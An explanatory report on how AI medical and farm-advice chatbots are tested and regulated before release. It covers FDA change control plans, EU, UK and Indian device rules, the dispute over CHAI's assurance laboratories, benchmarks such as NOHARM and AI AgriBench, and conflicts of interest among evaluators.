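In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets the developer get certain changes approved in advance. The plan describes the changes, the tests each must pass and the possible effects on patients. If a change fits the plan and passes its tests, the developer can release it without applying again. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, and Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve them in 2022.

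A plan for a triage chatbot might allow its developer to switch to a newer LLM from the same supplier. The new version would have to miss no more emergencies than the old one on a fresh set of cases, meet a minimum standard in every language and pass a short silent run. The plan might exclude adding advice on children, because that would change the intended use. Crowell advises developers to start writing the plan while designing the product, because they must submit it with their original application.

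The comparison should cover individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the old version misses six of 1,000 emergencies and the new one misses five, with only one case in common. The total has improved, but the new version misses four emergencies that the old one caught. If all four involve pregnant women, the developer should not release the new version.

The discussion paper suggests repeating the original benchmarks after a change and asks how developers can detect changes that a supplier makes. A contract can require the supplier to announce changes, and the developer can ask to stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one. This works only until the supplier withdraws the old version. Innolitics has proposed running a test every night to catch unannounced changes. This would detect a large shift quickly, but a small test could easily miss a rise in rare errors.

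Developers often know little about the model they build on. The FDA therefore raises the idea of a voluntary master file, in which a model's supplier would confidentially give the agency details such as the model's design, training data sources and known failures in healthcare, along with commitments to announce updates. Developers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission, but would still have to test their own products. The FDA recognises that suppliers have little incentive to disclose this information, so the idea may depend on whether medical customers insist on disclosure.

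### The European Union, the United Kingdom and India

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for a medical purpose. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. In these classes, an independent organisation authorised by a government, called a notified body, must check the evidence before release. The developer must present a clinical evaluation, which does not always require a new trial.

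The EU's AI Act treats AI medical devices that need review by a notified body as high-risk and adds requirements for data quality, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these requirements from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to 2 August 2028. Neither date has arrived, so the EU's medical device rules still determine what a developer must show. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements and regulating their AI through the device rules instead.

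The UK also regulates medical devices according to their intended purpose. Its rules place more software in the lowest class, Class I, than the EU's do, and the makers of most Class I devices can declare their own products compliant. In 2024 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock, a programme where companies work with the regulator and the health service on products that existing rules fit poorly. The programme can help developers decide what evidence to collect, but taking part does not mean a product has been approved.

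India regulates medical software under its Medical Devices Rules of 2017, which group devices into four classes, from A to D. Developers need a licence, and products in the higher classes face closer review. In October 2025 the national regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, published draft guidance on medical device software. India has no general AI law that requires tests before release, and the AI governance guidelines its government issued in November 2025 are voluntary.

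All three systems therefore share the American system's weakness. A general chatbot can usually avoid device review if its developer claims no medical purpose, even when millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

### Where farming needs no test

Developers can release a farm advice chatbot in the United States, the EU or India without a regulator's approval. The EU's AI Act does not list farm advice as a high-risk use, but since August 2026 it has required developers to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI system. That requirement would not have saved the sesame crop in Anhui, because the farmer knew he was using a chatbot.

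Pesticide law is much stricter, but it regulates the chemical and the person who uses it. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency must register a pesticide before anyone can sell it, and using it in a way that conflicts with its label is illegal. The EU and India also require approval before sale. A chatbot can therefore recommend an illegal use without any review, and the farmer who follows the advice breaks the law.

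Human advisers face more rules than chatbots do. The EU requires professional pesticide advisers to have training and a certificate, and California requires a licence to recommend pesticides for farm use. Lawmakers wrote these rules with people in mind, and certifying a company's agronomist doesn't show that the company's chatbot gives safe doses.

A farmer may also struggle to get compensation afterwards. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It allows claims for injuries, but not for damage to property used only for professional purposes. A farmer poisoned because of a chatbot's advice might therefore have a claim under the directive, while one who lost a commercial crop would have to rely on a contract or national law.

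Autonomous machines face more regulation because they can injure people. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires that a supervisor be able to stop self-driving machines remotely. Most makers can assess their own machines, but an independent assessor, called a notified body, must take part if a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". Tractors go through a separate vehicle approval.

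These rules cover safety but not how well a machine farms. They apply to a camera system that stops a robot when a child steps in front of it, because that is a safety function, but not to one that only tells weeds from sesame. A weeding robot could therefore comply with the regulation even if it destroyed the crop.

Self-driving tractors need no federal approval before sale in the United States, although general workplace safety law applies. California's rules have long required an operator at the controls of most self-propelled farm machines while they move. Spray drones need permission from aviation regulators in the United States and India, but those checks cover flying and handling chemicals, not whether the drone sprays the right herbicide.

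Any requirement to test farm-advice systems before release therefore has to come from someone other than a regulator. A ministry or donor that pays for a chatbot can write one into the contract. The contract could require the developer to check every pesticide recommendation against the current national register, and to repeat the check whenever the register or the model changes.

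## Who should run the tests

A ministry or donor that writes a test into its contract still has to decide who will run it. The developer knows the product best but makes money if it passes. Outsiders usually have less to gain from a pass, but they also have less access to the product. The table compares six possible evaluators.

| Evaluator | Access and knowledge | Who usually pays | What it gains from a good result | Tests it can run |
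|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The whole product, its past failures and its usage records | The developer | Sales | Almost any, on every version |
| Hospital, clinic or farm service that will use the product | Its own records, staff and users | The organisation itself | Support for a purchase it may already have made | Past local records, silent trials, checks with its own users |
| Academic group | Experts, partner hospitals or farms, but often only outside access to the product | Research grants, sometimes the developer | Publications | Expert-written cases, experiments, randomised trials |
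| Industry consortium | Members' products, data and experts | Members and grants | Credibility for members' products | Shared benchmarks and standards |
| Public test centre | Laboratories, hospitals and farms | Taxpayers, and companies at a discount | Proof that its funding is worthwhile | Laboratory, simulation and field tests, clinical studies |
| Commercial auditor | Whatever the client supplies, plus data from partners | The developer or the buyer | Repeat business | Tests on past records, security checks, surveys |

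Only the developer can test a product before it leaves the company, but a buyer should not rely on those results alone. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, did much worse in the University of Michigan's tests than in Epic's own.

Outside testers have interests too. A university may have a rival product, as Penn State does in farm advice, and a surprising failure makes a more interesting paper than an expected success. A hospital that has already paid for a system may not want to learn that it works badly.

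### How many hospitals test their AI tools

In a study reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota School of Public Health and colleagues analysed 2,425 US hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from their electronic records supplier. Among those using predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data, but only 44% had checked for bias.

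Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to run local checks if they had higher profit margins, belonged to a larger group, or built their own models. A hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one. Healthcare Dive adds that rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to use predictive models at all.

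Testing has since become more common. In the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% had checked all or most for bias, up from 63% and 44% in 2023. The 2023 figures are close to Nong's, so hers probably leave out hospitals that checked only a few models. Including those hospitals raises the 2024 figures to 82% and 74%.

These figures may make testing look more thorough than it is. About half of hospitals did not answer the 2024 survey, and 15% of those with predictive AI did not know whether anyone had checked its accuracy. A hospital could also truthfully report an accuracy check that covered only 50 patients. The survey covers predictive models, so it provides little evidence about chatbots. No similar survey of farm advice services appears to exist.

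### Whether small organisations can afford local tests

The case for local testing is that the same product can behave differently in different places. Epic's second sepsis model needed a different alarm threshold in each hospital system. A farm chatbot that gives legal pesticide advice in Kenya may give illegal advice in Bihar. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, also recommends local testing. CHAI's *Definitions* describes its testing framework, in which a hospital validates a system locally before starting even a pilot.

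The main objection is cost. Brian Anderson, who leads CHAI, told Fierce Healthcare (*CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*) that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. A rural clinic has no such budget, and a farmers' cooperative may not employ an agronomist.

But that hospital was paying for continuous oversight, which costs far more than one test before release. Small organisations can also share much of the work. If a set of expert-written farming questions with a tested LLM grader cost €60,000 to produce, 200 cooperatives could share it for €300 each.

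Each cooperative would then need only a short check of its own. Two extension officers could each review 200 answers about local crops, which would take about 33 hours of work in total at five minutes per answer. If they found no dangerous answers, the true rate of such answers would probably be below 1.5%. The check could miss a rare error, but it would quickly expose a chatbot that keeps recommending products no local shop sells.

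Companies that sell patient-records software supply many of the models hospitals use, so they could build a standard test into that software for small hospitals. Because a company would then be testing its own product, each hospital should choose how the test defines the disease and receive the full results.

### The dispute over CHAI's laboratories

CHAI originally planned to share the cost nationally. In December 2023 its leaders proposed a network of "assurance laboratories" that would test health AI against agreed standards before hospitals bought it. According to Becker's Hospital Review, they argued that some patients will get worse AI than others if hospitals have different standards and resources, and that an independent tester is less likely to be biased. Anderson later described a network of about 30 laboratories, spread across the country so that their data would cover different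 populations.

CHAI's chair expected major universities to host the testing laboratories, but critics objected to having them run the tests. Reader (2024) quotes Julie Yoo, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who pointed out that several of the proposed reviewers had programmes to develop AI businesses. A laboratory might therefore have to judge a competitor of its own university's product. This conflict was real, although Yoo also had an interest because her firm invests in health startups.

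Some Republicans in Congress agreed with her. Gizmodo reports that Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw signs of attempted regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* that four members of Congress asked the US health department to stop supporting the laboratories.

CHAI had also not settled who would pay. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* describes an October 2024 meeting where about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing who the main customers would be and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. CHAI's own income raised similar questions because its founding health systems, including Duke and the Mayo Clinic, had pledged $1.25 million, and some startups shared revenue with it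 instead of paying a membership fee.

The plan collapsed in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that doctors and nurses turned out to be more interested in monitoring AI after installation than in testing it before purchase. CHAI began working mainly with companies that sell software for managing AI. One partner, BeeKeeper AI, still does something close to the original plan. It runs different companies' heart failure models on patient data from two medical schools, inside a secure system.

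In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, a senior health department official, and FDA commissioner Marty Makary attacked CHAI in the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They argued that companies should not regulate a technology they profit from, and that taxpayers should not fund laboratories the government cannot hold accountable. Microsoft and Amazon later left CHAI.

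Their argument about accountability is serious, but they exaggerated when they wrote that the Biden administration had given CHAI the power to regulate startups. Developers never needed CHAI's approval to sell a product. O'Neill himself stressed that CHAI had no regulatory authority, according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review. The plan's failure left small hospitals without the shared testing it had promised.

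### ARISE and its private cases

Clinicians and researchers at academic medical centres founded the ARiSE Healthcare Network in 2024. It runs the public ranking for the NOHARM benchmark and sets out the rules in its *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*. A company that wants to be ranked gives the organisers an automated connection to its product. The organisers send the cases themselves and review the results by hand before publishing them. The product has five minutes to answer each case, which leaves little time for a person to improve the answer.

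A full run with a large model costs roughly $125 to $400 in computing, sometimes more, so even a small developer can afford it. ARISE keeps most of the cases private, so companies cannot prepare for them.

One weakness is that the company supplies the connection, which may not lead to the version its customers use. Whenever Wu and colleagues tested a product both ways, it scored lower when the cases were typed in by hand than when they were sent through the automated connection. They ran the two kinds of test at different times, so updates may explain the gap. ARISE could check whether the versions differ by opening ordinary customer accounts and repeating part of the test without warning the company.

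Universities, foundations and US government agencies funded the NOHARM researchers, and the funders had no role in the study. However, three of the researchers have worked as consultants or visiting researchers for Google or Google DeepMind, and one of the three also consults for Meta. They disclose these links. OpenAI's models ranked first among the general-purpose ones, so the ranking shows no obvious favouritism towards Google or Meta.

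### AI AgriBench and its members

The Center for Digital Agriculture at the University of Illinois leads the AI AgriBench consortium. The founding members include Bayer Crop Science, John Deere, Microsoft, the chatbot developer Kissan AI and the Extension Foundation. Farmers Business Network, Taranis, Precision Development and Digital Green joined later. Companies, charities and universities anywhere can apply if they have relevant expertise.

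The testing method came from AIFARMS, a federally funded research institute, and volunteer experts reviewed the questions. The consortium's launch announcement includes no budget and no information about whether members pay fees.

AI AgriBench's members know what farmers ask, and several advise hundreds of thousands of farmers. But many also make the kinds of product that the benchmark ranks. It includes CropWizard, which comes from the same research project as the benchmark, and the Extension Foundation's ExtensionBot. The organisers reported that neither was significantly more accurate than the same language models without added documents. Publishing this unflattering result counts in their favour.

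Future versions of the test may be harder to keep neutral, because the consortium plans to add questions about which seed and other products a farmer should choose. Bayer sells seed and pesticides, so it will have a direct interest in which answers count as correct. Experts with no ties to the sellers should write the reference answers to these questions.

AI AgriBench also has weaker protection against cheating than ARISE. Developers run the test themselves, so a dishonest one could have an agronomist correct the answers before submitting them. The organisers could prevent this by sending the questions directly to each product, as ARISE does.

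### Europe's public test centres

The European Union subsidises testing in four sectors, including health and farming. LNE, France's national testing laboratory, says that companies receive the subsidy as a discount on the price of each service.

The health network, TEF-Health, began in January 2023 as a five-year project and has 52 partners in nine countries, according to the Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health Call #3* (2026). The partners can supply patient data, test a product in a simulated clinic or help run a study with patients. The table gives some Belgian prices for May 2026 from TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026).

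| Service | Provider | Full price | Reduced price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a model's performance | Multitel, a research centre | €1,000–1,300 a day | €700–1,000 a day |
| Testing and validating a model | CETIC, a research centre | €1,144 a day | €858 a day |
| AI evaluation | VITO, a research organisation | €175 an hour | €0–100 an hour |
| Clinical validation | HUmani, a group of five hospitals | €63–265 an hour | €48–202 an hour |
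| Statistical analysis | HUmani | €265 an hour | €202 an hour |

Twenty days of performance testing at Multitel would cost €20,000 to €26,000 at full price and €14,000 to €20,000 at the reduced price. According to TEF-Health's platform, small and medium-sized companies get the discounts, while larger ones pay each country's standard rates.

From January to April 2026, small and medium-sized companies could apply to the Health Data Hub, a French public body, for free help with validation studies. This included access to health databases and computing for three years. Applicants had to be based in the EU or the wider European Economic Area, have no owners from outside that area, and have received no more than €300,000 in state aid over the previous three years. They also needed a product that had already worked in realistic conditions, and their own staff to take part.

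The farming network, agrifoodTEF, has €60 million in funding and runs until January 2028, according to Fondazione Edmund Mach's *AgriFoodTEF Test and Experimentation Facilities for the Agri Food Domain*. The European Commission reports that it offers more than 200 services and aims to help over 5,000 innovators, at least three-quarters of them small or medium-sized. If the €60 million were split evenly among 5,000 innovators, each would receive €12,000, enough for about ten days of testing at TEF-Health's Belgian rates.

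Some test sites are free for smaller companies. One is in Uppsala, Sweden, where RISE offers tests on crops and livestock (*Test your innovations in AI and robotics for agriculture*). According to agrifoodTEF, its experts write a test plan with the company, help test the product under controlled conditions and on real farms, and then write an independent report that the company can show to customers and investors.

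Futurium's *agrifoodTEF, where Europe tests its AI future* reports that AgroWizard, a system that measures trees from images, processed up to 10,000 trees an hour, compared with a few hundred by hand. It also mentions fewer human errors but doesn't report how often the system measures a tree wrongly, which a nursery would need to know.

The centres make testing much cheaper, but they exist partly to help companies reach the market. agrifoodTEF gives its report to the company, and its description of the service does not mention publishing bad results. Multitel sells both model evaluation and help with improving models, and the same team should not do both for one product. Both networks mainly serve European companies, so they do little for a developer of farm advice in Kenya or India.

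### Conflicts of interest in practice

Companies can selectively advertise the results of independent tests. Phull (2026), Doximity's chief medical officer, reports in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that the company's medical assistant scored higher on NOHARM than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

A hospital choosing between clinical tools would learn little from the post, which gives no score and does not compare the assistant with other clinical tools. Wu and colleagues found no significant differences in severe error rates among the four clinical tools in their main comparison. Phull also links the result to Doximity's system of physician reviews, but the benchmark did not test whether those reviews made the answers safer.

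A large number of ratings can also make a result look stronger than it is. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results* reports that a radiology company publicised the preliminary results of an independent test that included its model. In that test, 113 radiologists made 2,840 ratings without knowing which system had written each report. They rated only 117 reports, about 24 times each on average, and extra ratings of the same report add much less information than ratings of new reports would.

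A developer may also fund a study of its own product, as OpenAI did with the 2025 study of AI Consult in Kenya. OpenAI had no role in designing or analysing the randomised trial that followed, which makes the trial's findings easier to trust. The trial's results were less impressive, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's money biased the first study. The two studies had different main outcomes, and clinicians' notes improved in both.

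In farming, Collis and colleagues wrote about services that their own organisations had supported. The Gates Foundation funded the AIEP initiative, the German development agency GIZ ran it, and both employ some of the researchers. The researchers used an outside company for the farmer survey and reported complaints as well as praise, but they did not measure whether harvests improved.

### Safeguards that make results easier to trust

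Keeping test cases private stops developers from preparing the answers, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the reference answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could question the reference answer for the asthma case only because they had the vignettes. Organisers can get some of both benefits by publishing a sample, as ARISE does, and releasing old cases when they replace them.

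Graders should be independent of the developer, as the FDA has suggested. They should not know which product produced an answer, and their pay should not depend on the result. The developer can explain how its product works but should not choose the graders or change the marks.

A published protocol is a plan that the testers make public before they start. It should specify the exact product version, the number of cases, the main measure, the pass mark, and when a company can ask for a repeat. Otherwise a company could blame every bad result on an outdated version. If the testers allow a repeat, they should publish both results, as Wu and colleagues did.

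Testers should also publish failures. Suppose the same ten equally good products enter five rankings, and chance alone decides the winners. Any one product then has a 41% chance of coming first in at least one ranking, and its developer can advertise that result and ignore the others. To prevent this, organisers can require every company to agree before the test that its score will be published.

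Testing organizations can accept industry money without giving donors control. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI reasoning, accepts donations from AI companies and names all its donors. It gives them no special access to its private tests and does not withhold, edit or delay results at a sponsor's request. Organizations that run medical and farming benchmarks could adopt the same rules.

### Who decides what to measure

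Doctors and agronomists usually decide what counts as a good answer. NOHARM told its physicians to consider only medical harm and ignore cost. This makes the safety score clearer, but a recommended scan does not help a patient who can't afford it. Nurses might notice other problems, since many of the omissions in the study concerned counselling and follow-up, which nurses often handle.

Other rankings also leave patients out. AHA's *New Collaborative Will Publicly Rank Top Health Care AI Applications* (2024) describes the Healthcare AI Challenge, in which clinicians rate models' answers on tasks such as interpreting medical images. Only verified health professionals can take part in challenges that count towards the ranking. This restriction is reasonable for reading scans, but patients can better judge whether an explanation makes sense to them.

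Experts can miss what matters to farmers. The agronomists' high marks in the AIEP tests did little to predict farmers' later complaints about the services. If farmers had helped write the marking criteria, they might have included whether a nearby shop sells the recommended product. Extension workers could supply the shops' product lists and the local names for pests.

Funders can require the involvement of clinicians or patients, but they don't always give it much weight. In the Health Data Hub's call, it was one of four criteria that together counted for 15 of 100 points, so a company could win free services without having spoken to any patients.

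It would be better for patients and farmers to choose the outcomes and harms that matter most and for experts to write the reference answers, because a patient usually can't tell whether a dose is safe. For example, before testing a fertiliser chatbot, a developer could ask 20 farmers, including women and tenants, about the last time advice failed them. The developer could then write a group of test questions for each kind of failure.

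### How to divide the work

Device makers generally want developers to do most of the testing under existing quality rules. Their best argument is speed, since a developer can run thousands of cases on the day a model changes. It also makes sense for the company that profits from a product to pay for testing it. But a developer can't know how the product will work in every clinic or district, and it has a reason to interpret unclear results favourably.

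Local testing would show how a product works in each place. But if 1,000 hospitals each wrote their own test cases for the same chatbot, they would duplicate most of the work, and many would do it badly.

Shared laboratories would solve that problem by doing the expensive work once. But a few of them could become gatekeepers and delay their competitors' products. O'Neill and Makary would rather have many organisations offer advice without any of them acting as a regulator. That approach makes it easier for startups to enter the market, but leaves small hospitals to work out which certificates to trust. Fierce Healthcare reports that several organisations announced certification programmes for health AI in late 2025.

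A combination would work better than any of these alone. Developers should test every version and publish the results. If a product could cause serious harm, an independent organisation should also test it on private test cases. At least two such organisations should exist for each kind of product, so that no single one can block a competitor. The hospital or farm service would then check what outsiders can't, such as the right alarm threshold, the local pesticide rules and whether staff see the warnings. For a low-risk product, the developer's published results and a brief local check may be enough.

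Independent testers also need an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the companies they test. Developers could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and a separate body could use it to hire the testers. In farming, donors are better able to pay than most cooperatives. The Gates Foundation supported all five AIEP services and could pay one outside team to test them every season, in the languages their farmers speak. Agronomists have already written a shared set of questions that the team could use.
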